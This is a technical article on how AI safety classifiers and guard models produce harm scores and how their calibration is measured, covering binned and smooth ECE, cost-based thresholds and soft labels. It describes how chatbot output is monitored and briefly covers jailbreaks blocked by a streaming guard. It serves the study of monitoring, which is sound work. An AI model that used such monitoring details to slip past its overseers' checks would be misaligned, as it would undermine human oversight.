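# Calibration of safety classifiers and the smooth expected calibration error

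## How a safety classifier produces a harm score

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text harmful or harmless and gives a score for that label. Companies that run products built on language models use these classifiers to screen users' messages and the model's replies. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and people tend to read it as a probability, so that 0.8 means an 80% chance that the text is harmful. This is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful. Smooth expected calibration error (smooth ECE) measures how far a classifier is from being calibrated.

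### What guard models screen

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained further to judge text. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It performs two tasks. In prompt classification it judges the user's message, and in response classification it judges the chatbot's answer, with the message as context. It uses the same weights for both tasks, and only the wording of its instructions changes. Those instructions also contain the policy, a numbered list of categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, with a description of what counts under each. "Harmful" therefore always means harmful under some written policy, and two guard models can disagree about a text simply because their developers defined harm differently.

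Operators handle flagged text differently. In the simplest arrangement, described by Liu, Huang and colleagues in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the system rejects a flagged prompt or blocks a flagged response. Other arrangements are more graded. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, and according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a less capable model answers most flagged requests, while attempts to extract a model's reasoning get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. They flag some harmless requests too. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

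In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI suggests filtering content, queueing it for human review, or intervening with the accounts that submit it. Researchers also use guard models to grade attacks on chatbots and to measure how often a model refuses (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Reconstructed*).

### From a verdict to a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Llama Guard's developers trained it to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token. The printed word is the verdict. The two logits behind it give a score:

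$$f = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here z is the logit of each label token and f is the harm probability. Liu and colleagues computed scores this way for nine guard models, substituting "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no", when a model's instructions called for those words.

Suppose the logit for "unsafe" is 2.1 and the logit for "safe" is 0.7. Their exponentials are 8.17 and 2.01, so f = 8.17 / 10.18 = 0.80. f depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, the gap of 1.4 here gives 0.80, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

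The formula ignores every other token in the vocabulary by choice. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, a 2026 paper on models that judge images together with text, uses the two-token score throughout but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails adapted to a local language setting, instead uses the first token's probability under the ordinary softmax if that token is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe". Suppose, in the example above, that all other tokens together hold a quarter of the probability. "Unsafe" then has 0.60 and "safe" has 0.15, so the *TWGuard* score is 0.60, while the two-token formula gives 0.80. If the two logits are swapped, the scores are 0.40 and 0.20. The *TWGuard* score in effect adds the other tokens' probability to the label the model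 didn't pick. The two methods give nearly the same score when the other tokens have almost no probability, as one would hope is the case for a guard model trained to answer with one of two words.

Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a stated policy. *ShieldGemma* (2024) adds two adjustable constants to the formula. It divides both log-likelihoods by a temperature T before exponentiating, then adds a constant α to the numerator and 2α to the denominator. With T = 2 and α = 0, the score of 0.80 falls to 0.67. A positive α also pulls the score towards 0.5. Neither constant can move a score across 0.5, so the verdict stays the same. The paper's results use T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the original formula.

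When a policy has several categories, their scores must be combined into one. ShieldGemma's developers ask about each type of harm separately and take the highest probability as the overall score, and Inan and colleagues did the same for commercial moderation tools that return one score per category. If the category scores are accurate, the highest equals or understates the probability that at least one category applies. Classifiers with more than two labels raise a similar problem. Generative Qwen3Guard, presented in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has a middle label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. Its strict mode counts these texts as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe, so anyone who wants a single harm probability must first decide how to count the middle label.

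### Other kinds of score

Label tokens are convenient because a language model already has them. A developer can instead replace the model's output layer with a classifier head, a small layer trained to produce a score directly. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built some of their comparison models this way in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The Qwen Team added classifier heads to a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which scores each token as the chatbot writes it so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

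An activation probe needs even less computation. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1), and its input is the internal state of the chatbot being monitored. The chatbot computes that state anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses six orders of magnitude less than a separate language model would. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has since put such probes into its public Gemini service.

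LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, estimates how likely the text is given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", rather than how likely each label is given the text. It subtracts the "safe" log-likelihood from the "unsafe" one and passes the difference through a sigmoid. The result is a harm probability under the assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, which is seldom true for a public chatbot.

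One can also ask a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This verbalised confidence can be used even when a provider does not expose logits. Some tools return no probability. For example, Microsoft's Azure content safety service gave a severity from 0 to 6 when Inan and colleagues tested it.

### Thresholds, error rates and ranking

To act on a score, an operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The table shows ten invented texts in order of score, four of them harmful. The last three columns give the results of setting the threshold at each row's score.

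| Text | Score | Truth | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0.93 | harmless | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| C | 0.88 | harmful | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| D | 0.74 | harmful | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| E | 0.61 | harmless | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| F | 0.42 | harmless | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| G | 0.35 | harmful | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| H | 0.12 | harmless | 100% | 67% | 50% |
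| I | 0.05 | harmless | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| J | 0.02 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. A threshold of 0.5 flags texts A to E, which include three of the four harmful texts (75% recall) and two of the six harmless ones (a 33% false-positive rate). Precision is 60%, because three of the five flagged texts are harmful. Papers on guard models often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 here.

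Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful, which is 40% in the table. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If only 100 of 10,000 texts were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 75 harmful texts and 3,300 harmless ones, and its precision would drop from 60% to about 2%.

Two summary measures don't require choosing a threshold. The first, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table has four harmful texts and six harmless ones, which make 24 pairs. Text A outscores all six harmless texts, C and D outscore five each, and G outscores three, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

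AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the list and average the precision at each harmful text. Here, the precisions are 100%, 67%, 75% and 57%, which average to about 0.75. Random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the dataset, so AUPRC figures from datasets with different shares are not directly comparable. Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps in picking a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC values for its moderation model from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, based on tests run in September 2024.

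Both measures depend only on the order of the scores and average over thresholds that no operator would use. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' probes for detecting high-stakes conversations matched medium-sized language models on AUROC. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

### Uses of the number beyond the verdict

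The most direct use is setting the threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two rules for guardrail classifiers. One maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless texts not flagged, which puts the threshold at 0.74 in the table. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, here 0.35, so that every known harmful text is flagged. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

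All these rules need labelled examples, but with a calibrated score f the operator can calculate the threshold directly from how bad each kind of error is. If letting a harmful text through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the expected loss is 9f for letting a text through and 1 − f for blocking it, so the operator should block whenever f exceeds 0.1. If the score is uncalibrated, this calculation gives the wrong threshold. A threshold fitted to data can also become outdated. OpenAI warns its customers that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

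Scores are also hard to compare between classifiers, because a score of 0.7 from one guard model may not mean the same risk as 0.7 from another. A classifier that ranks texts well but scores them all too high can have a low F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Providers' claims about their own scores are hard to check from outside. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the company calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match with each category. Liu and colleagues nonetheless left commercial moderation services out of their measurements, arguing that a black-box model's scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

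Developers also use scores to select uncertain cases for review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a Bangla-language guard, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Of the remaining prompts, it sends those with no label probability above 0.55 to review and allows the others. A larger model can do this review. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology, and a slower reasoning model then reviews that content. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe and passed only the cases that scored between them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they passed on about 8% of cases, the probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

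McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send the texts their probe classified with the least certainty to a larger model. Normally these would be the texts that score near 0.5, but the probe's scores were not calibrated well enough for 0.5 to indicate the most uncertainty. They instead sent the texts with scores closest to the median. This works on their test sets, where half the examples are high-stakes. In traffic where harm is rare, the median text is almost certainly harmless, so the larger model would review the wrong texts.

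## What calibration means for a harm probability

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the texts that it scores f, a fraction f are harmful. With y = 1 for a harmful text and y = 0 for a harmless one, the condition is

$$E[y \mid f] = f$$

for every score the classifier gives. The left-hand side is the calibration function, μ(f), which is the actual rate of harm among texts scored f. If 60% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful, then μ(0.8) = 0.6, and the classifier overestimates harm at that score by 0.2. If 90% of them are harmful, it underestimates harm by 0.1.

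Calibration is a property of groups of texts. If half of the texts scored 0.5 are harmful, the classifier is calibrated at that score, whether every text is a borderline case or half are plainly harmful, half are plainly innocent, and the classifier fails to separate them. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) describes the hidden spread within such a group as the variance of the individual probabilities around μ(f). In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every text a score equal to the prevalence is calibrated but useless for screening. Calibration also depends on the mix of texts, so a calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when the prevalence changes.

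### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram is a plot of the estimated calibration function. The simplest way to draw one is to sort the texts by score, cut the list into groups and plot one point per group, with the group's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of harmful texts on the vertical axis. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The classifier overestimates harm where the points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above.

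The ten invented texts in the previous section's table can be split by score into two groups of five. The top five have an average score of 0.83, and three of them are harmful, so their point (0.83, 0.60) lies well below the diagonal. The bottom five average 0.19, and one is harmful, so their point (0.19, 0.20) is almost on it. This picture is very rough, because one more harmful text in either group would raise that group's point by 0.20.

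Binned expected calibration error (binned ECE) is the average vertical distance between the diagram's points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each group. Here it is 0.12. It doesn't show whether the classifier overestimates or underestimates harm.

### Harm probability and confidence

Most papers on guard models measure the calibration of confidence, the probability given to the predicted label, max(f, 1 − f), rather than the harm probability f. A text scored 0.1 gets the label "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9. Liu and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. They sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on making guard models robust to paraphrase, uses the same definition, as does *Safety-Flag*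 (Hu, 2026), which tests general-purpose models and guard models on seven safety benchmarks.

A reliability diagram for confidence has accuracy on its vertical axis. The horizontal axis in Hu's diagrams starts at 0.5, because confidence is the larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 and so can't be lower. A point below the diagonal here means overconfidence, with fewer verdicts correct than the confidence implies. The wrong verdicts could be false alarms, misses or both.

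A classifier's confidence in its predicted labels can be perfectly calibrated even when its harm probabilities are miscalibrated at every score. Suppose a classifier scores half of all texts 0.8, and 60% of these are harmful. It scores the other half 0.2, and none of these are harmful.

| Harm probability | Share of texts | Actual rate of harm | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 0.8 | 60% |
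| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0.8 | 100% |
| All texts | 100% | 30% | 0.8 | 80% |

Every verdict has a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the verdicts are correct, so the confidence error is zero. But every harm probability is 0.2 too high. The average harm probability is 0.5, while only 30% of the texts are harmful.

The errors cancel because binning by confidence puts texts scored c in the same bin as texts scored 1 − c. A classifier that overestimates harm is overconfident when it labels a text harmful and underconfident when it labels a text harmless. In the example, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and falls short by 0.2 in the second. A classifier whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low is overconfident in both groups, so nothing cancels and its two errors are equal.

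The confidence error therefore cannot exceed the harm-probability error if both are computed exactly, without bins or sampling noise. A high confidence error means the harm-probability error is also high, but a classifier with a low confidence error may still overestimate or underestimate harm throughout.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a binned ECE of 4.3% for a guard model and concludes that its "harmful probability" is well calibrated. That may be true, but this ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the harm probability is calibrated. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, check the two separately. They compute binned ECE on the harm probability by comparing the average score in each of 15 bins with the share of unsafe items there. They also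 compare average confidence with accuracy. For a typical wording of the prompt, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

The threshold of 0.1 in the previous section, for a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, is one case of a general rule. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless text and c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If f is calibrated, blocking a text has an expected cost of c_FP(1 − f), and letting it through has an expected cost of c_FN f. Blocking is cheaper when

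$$f > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

This applies a principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that holds for any number of classes: given the probability of each class, choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, which puts the threshold at 0.2. For a text scored 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 if the operator blocks it and 1.2 if the operator lets it through, so the operator blocks it. But if only 10% of the texts scored 0.3 are harmful, the true expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, and blocking is the wrong choice. The result can be worse with the classifier in the table above. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the operator would block all traffic, including the half that contains no harm.

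If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, although in many decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, a miss is much worse.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that if an operator's trade-off between missed harms and false alarms never changes, the score needs to be accurate only at the threshold, because above and below it only the order matters. Calibration over the whole range is useful when the trade-off varies, for example when one guard model serves both a children's app and a security company. Each customer can then work out its own threshold without labelling new data.

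The same reasoning can include human review. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds for a calibrated classifier and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If review costs c_R, it has a lower expected cost than letting a text through once f exceeds c_R/c_FN, and blocking has a lower expected cost than review once f exceeds 1 − c_R/c_FP. Costs of 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss give thresholds of 0.05 and 0.8, the same as in the paper's example, where the system refers heart patients with scores between them to a human. Real moderators make mistakes, which raises the expected cost of review and narrows the range of scores for which it is the best choice.

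### What event the probability refers to

Calibration can be defined for any event, so someone has to decide what y = 1 means. Usually it means the text violates a written policy. Of the benchmarks in *Safety-Flag*, one labels a chatbot's answer harmful if any of 14 categories applies, another treats descriptions of immoral actions as harmful, and a third, ToxiGen, uses people's ratings of toxicity from 1 to 5. A score calibrated for one of these events may not be calibrated for the others.

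Labels can also depart from the policy they are meant to follow. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks. Overall, the models agreed well with the existing labels, with kappa values of 0.89 and 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On Aegis, one of the six, the values were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The Aegis sample had only 25 items, but this disagreement suggests that some of the calibration error measured on Aegis comes from its labels.

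The event can instead be a person's judgement. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators call a text harmful. If y is the vote of an annotator picked at random, the right score for this text is 0.7. If y is the majority verdict, the right score is 1. A classifier that scores many such texts can't be calibrated for both events, and a dataset that includes only the majority verdict can be used to measure calibration only for the second. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu counts ToxiGen ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and ratings of 1 and 2 as harmless, and drops every item rated 3, though these are the texts for which a middling score would be most appropriate.

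### Soft labels

A soft label is a probability, such as the share of annotators who call a text harmful. Leznik (2026) proposes a calibration measure for such labels in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. SMECE sorts texts into bins by score, as binned ECE does, but compares each bin's average score with its average label probability. With ordinary 0/1 labels, the two measures are identical. SMECE is unrelated to smooth ECE (smECE), which uses no bins.

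Leznik tests SMECE on simulated data in which the true probability of each label is known. One model outputs this probability, and another is overconfident. SMECE is 0 for the correct model and 0.077 for the overconfident one. Leznik then rounds the true probabilities at 0.5 to get 0/1 labels, and the order reverses, with a binned ECE of 0.115 for the correct model and 0.039 for the overconfident one. The correct model's error stays at 0.115 when the number of examples increases from 500 to 10,000.

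The rounding causes this reversal. If every text with a 70% chance of a "harmful" vote gets the label "harmful", then a score of 0.7 is too low for predicting the labels. Majority voting has the same effect. If one instead draws each label at random with its true probability, as when a single random annotator labels each text, about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 get the label "harmful", and the correct model's binned ECE shrinks to zero as the data grow. Leznik acknowledges this, but also mistakenly argues that ECE is lower for a score of 0.99 than for a score of 0.51 when the true probability is 0.51. Binned ECE averages the labels in a bin before taking the difference, so with enough data the gap is 0.48 for a score of 0.99 and zero for a score of 0.51.

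Soft labels are still worth having. The share of annotators who call a text harmful has the same average as the vote of a random annotator, so both have the same calibration function, but the share is less noisy. A dataset that keeps every vote therefore gives a more precise calibration estimate from the same number of texts, and it lets users decide later whether to predict the majority verdict.

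### The chance that an unfinished answer turns harmful

When a guard model screens an answer while the chatbot is writing it, the harm probability can also refer either to the text so far being harmful or to the answer becoming harmful if the chatbot continues. The guard in *FreoStream* (2026), like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, judges each token as it appears, so it assesses the text so far. An operator may prefer to know the second probability, which can be high even when the opening contains nothing objectionable.

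*Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates that risk by having the chatbot finish an incomplete answer several times. It scores each complete answer with an ordinary guard model and uses the average as a soft label for training. If most continuations are harmless, the label is low even when the chatbot's actual continuation was harmful.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use the same idea and measure calibration directly. For each unfinished answer, they sample 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, and CalibEval, a judge model they trained, labels each result safe or unsafe. ProbGuard learns to predict the share labelled unsafe, using the user's message and the chatbot's first few steps of output. At each step it receives the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, not just the token the chatbot chose. It doesn't use the chatbot's internal state, so one trained guard can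 monitor different chatbots.

The researchers compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods after ten tokens of each answer, using three chatbots and three sets of prompts. The table gives the binned ECE of four methods on two of the prompt sets. This ECE uses ten bins and compares harm probabilities with the soft targets, so it is the same measure as Leznik's.

| Method | PKU, Qwen3-8B | PKU, Llama3-8B | PKU, Gemma2-9B | S-Eval, Qwen3-8B | S-Eval, Llama3-8B | S-Eval, Gemma2-9B |
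|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.098 | 0.180 | 0.009 | 0.242 | 0.318 | 0.060 |
| ShieldHead | 0.539 | 0.127 | 0.242 | 0.372 | 0.094 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.422 | 0.358 | 0.257 | 0.274 |

ProbGuard had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations. ShieldHead, a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal state, did slightly better on the ninth, Llama3-8B on S-Eval. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and target) in all nine. Its calibration improved as the answer grew, with ECE falling from 0.023 after five tokens to 0.014 after twenty.

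The comparison puts the other guards at a disadvantage because most of them estimate the probability of a different event. Llama Guard 3 judges the conversation so far, and a harmful request can raise its score even if the chatbot is about to refuse. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced chatbots' answers with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank answer a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. Its ECE of 0.42 therefore shows that it is poor at predicting how unfinished answers will turn out, which its developers didn't train it to do. The figure is only weak evidence of its calibration on complete answers.

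ProbGuard's figures depend on the quality of its targets. A target based on 16 continuations typically differs by about 0.07 from one based on 128. The square of this is 0.005, so sampling noise may account for about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014 in the same setting. Errors by the judge, CalibEval, matter more. On 1,000 complete answers, it called 5.8% of the safe ones unsafe. If it does the same with sampled continuations, the target for an entirely safe opening would average about 0.06 instead of zero, and ProbGuard would learn to predict 0.06. A very low ECE therefore shows close agreement with CalibEval, but not necessarily with people. The probability also refers to a particular chatbot and sampling temperature (1.0 in these experiments), and an operator who changes either one changes the true risk.

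Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. Stopping answers based on their first ten tokens cut the average success rate of six attacks on Qwen3-8B from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so the test does not measure the false-positive rate.

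### Calibration error on harmful items only

Some evaluations compute calibration error separately for harmful and harmless texts. This seems natural, since an operator may care most about the harmful ones. But a calibrated classifier need not score harmful texts near 1. Suppose a classifier scores 2,000 texts as follows:

| Score | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
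| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 1,200 | 20% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its average score on the 700 harmful texts is 0.54. Since all of these texts are harmful, the calibration error on them alone is 0.46. The classifier is also 80% confident in every verdict, but it labels only 57% of the harmful texts and 92% of the harmless ones correctly. It therefore appears overconfident on harmful texts and underconfident on harmless ones, even though its confidence and accuracy over all texts are both exactly 80%. A developer could remove the error on harmful texts by having the classifier score every text 1.

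Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. In the paper's simulation, an ideal forecast had an average error of 0.64, and a forecast shifted upwards by 2.5 had an average error of 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the shifted forecast did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. The paper recommends grouping cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. Calibration concerns the distribution of outcomes given the forecast, which grouping by outcome does not measure.

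The label-conditional error reflects the direction of a classifier's mistakes. Hu reports confidence-based binned ECE by class for general-purpose models acting as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B has an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The low error on harmful items is not evidence of skill, because the model also flags 85% of the harmless items and so is bound to be correct on nearly all the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items, has the opposite pattern, with an error of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Hu reasonably presents these figures as following each model's dominant type of error, but the false-positive and miss rates give the same information more plainly.

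The choice of dataset can also cause this problem. Two of the seven prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench Prompt, contain no safe prompts, so any change that raises a guard model's harm scores tends to lower its ECE on them. One method they tried, contextual calibration, estimates a model's bias from its response to an empty input and corrects for it. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes all its scores strongly towards "harmful". WildGuard's confidence-based binned ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench Prompt. It rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation and from 5.0% to 25.5% on XSTest, both of which include safe prompts.

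The two harmful-only datasets also affect the ranking of guard models. Over all seven datasets, uncorrected WildGuard has the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and Nvidia's Aegis-Guard-Permissive averages 22.0%. Over the five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest average, at 15.5%, and WildGuard averages 18.1%.

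## Why binned calibration error misleads, and what distance to calibration measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's score and the actual rate of harm among texts with that score:

$$\text{ECE} = E\,|\mu(f) - f|$$

The average covers every text the classifier might receive, so the full name is population ECE. Nobody can read it off a test set, because most scores there occur only once and a single text doesn't reveal a rate of harm. Researchers instead use binned ECE, which for n texts in m bins is

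$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_j - \bar{f}_j\right|$$

where n_j is the number of texts in bin j, ȳ_j is the share of them that are harmful, and f̄_j is their average score. Nearly all published calibration figures for guard models are binned ECEs. The problems are the same for confidence as for harm probabilities.

### The choice of bins

Splitting the ten invented texts from the first section at 0.5 gave a binned ECE of 0.12. Other equal-width bins give other answers for the same scores and labels:

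| Number of bins | Binned ECE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 |

Text G, which is harmful but scores only 0.35, accounts for part of the increase. With two bins, it shares a bin with four harmless texts, and its gap of +0.65 cancels their negative gaps. With five bins, it has a bin to itself and adds 0.065 to the total. Splitting a bin can never lower binned ECE, because it can only reduce the cancelling between gaps of opposite sign. With one text per bin, binned ECE is the average distance between each text's score and its 0/1 label. A classifier reaches zero on that measure only if it is certain and right about every text, which is far more than calibration requires.

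### A small change in scores can cause a large change in ECE

Suppose a classifier receives only two texts, one harmless and one harmful, equally often, and scores both 0.5. Half of the texts scored 0.5 are harmful, so ECE is 0. A minor update then moves the harmless text to 0.49 and the harmful one to 0.51. Now none of the texts scored 0.49 are harmful and all of those scored 0.51 are, so each score is off by 0.49 and ECE jumps to 0.49. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a general form of this example to show that ECE is discontinuous, since an arbitrarily small change in scores can raise it from 0 to almost 0.5.

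Binned ECE can also jump when the bin boundaries move. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two texts and binned ECE is 0.49, but with 15 bins, both texts fall in the middle bin and binned ECE is 0. Researchers use both 10 and 15 bins for guard models. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar case with 1,000 samples and between 1 and 100 bins. Binned ECE was about 0 when the number of bins was odd and about 0.5 when it was even.

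They also proved that ECE is continuous at a classifier exactly when the classifier's ECE equals the average distance between each text's score and that text's own probability of being harmful. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0, so it meets this condition only if it gives every text its exact probability. For any other perfectly calibrated classifier, arbitrarily small changes to the scores can raise ECE by a fixed amount.

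Guard models often give nearly every text its own score. If each text has one definite label under the policy, μ(f) is then 0 or 1 at almost every score, and population ECE is the average distance between score and label, as with one text per bin. Błasiok and colleagues warn that, for this reason, ECE probably greatly overstates the miscalibration of neural networks.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

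Even a very large test set can't determine population ECE without further assumptions. Suppose a classifier gives every text a different score, all close to 0.5. If annotators would split evenly on every text, the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. If instead half of the texts are definitely harmful and half definitely harmless, with no pattern linking label to score, every score is off by about 0.5. When no text appears twice in the test set, the data look the same in both cases, with scores near 0.5 and labels that look random.

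Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version of this result for squared ECE, the average of the squared gaps. Squared ECE is about 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. For any estimator, there is some distribution of texts on which its average estimate is off by at least 0.125, and a larger sample doesn't help. To guarantee a smaller error, one has to assume that μ(f) changes gradually, so that texts with similar scores have similar rates of harm. Binning also depends on this assumption.

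Even when the assumption holds, binned ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose a bin holds ten texts, all scored 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of being harmful. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the ten labels usually won't split five to five. On average, the share of harmful texts differs from 0.5 by 0.12. Because binned ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, chance deviations in either direction raise it instead of canceling out across bins. With 1,000 texts in the bin, the average deviation falls to 0.013.

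Chatterjee and Barber show that a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores has an expected squared binned ECE of roughly K/(6n), where K is the number of bins and n is the number of texts. With 15 bins, its expected ordinary binned ECE is about 0.04 on 1,000 texts and 0.12 on 100 texts, even though its true calibration error is zero. This bias is smaller for a guard model whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because labels vary less at those scores.

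Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, scores alternate between 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low, switching 100 times across the range. The squared ECE is 0.04, but ten bins can detect at most 0.004 of it, because nearly all the errors cancel within bins. The best number of bins depends on the shape of μ(f), which the evaluator is trying to find out. They also tested four pretrained sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but not for the other two, while one bin for every 20 reviews consistently gave estimates that were too high.

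### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different starting point. The distance to calibration (dCE) is the smallest average change to a classifier's scores that would make it perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,|f - g|$$

In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, moving both scores to 0.5 makes the classifier perfectly calibrated. Each score changes by 0.01, so dCE is at most 0.01. The only other way to calibrate the classifier is to move the harmless text's score to 0 and the harmful text's to 1, which changes each score by 0.49, so dCE is exactly 0.01. Moving the scores from 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51 therefore raises dCE from 0 to 0.01, the same amount that each score moved. In general, dCE never changes by more than the average change in the scores.

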